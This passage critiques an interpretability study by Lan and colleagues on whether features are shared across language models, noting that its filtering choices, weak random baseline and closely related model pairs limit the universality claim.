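This supports only a partial form of universality. Lan and colleagues dropped pairs of features that responded mainly to punctuation, spaces or padding, and kept only those that shared at least one keyword among the tokens that activated them most. This filtering raised the scores considerably, so the results describe features that already had a plausible partner. Random pairing is also an easy baseline to beat, because even roughly matching features by subject would preserve some of the arrangement.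 The main comparisons were between closely related models, such as two sizes of Pythia or Llama 3 and Llama 3.1, which are more likely to share features than models from different developers.
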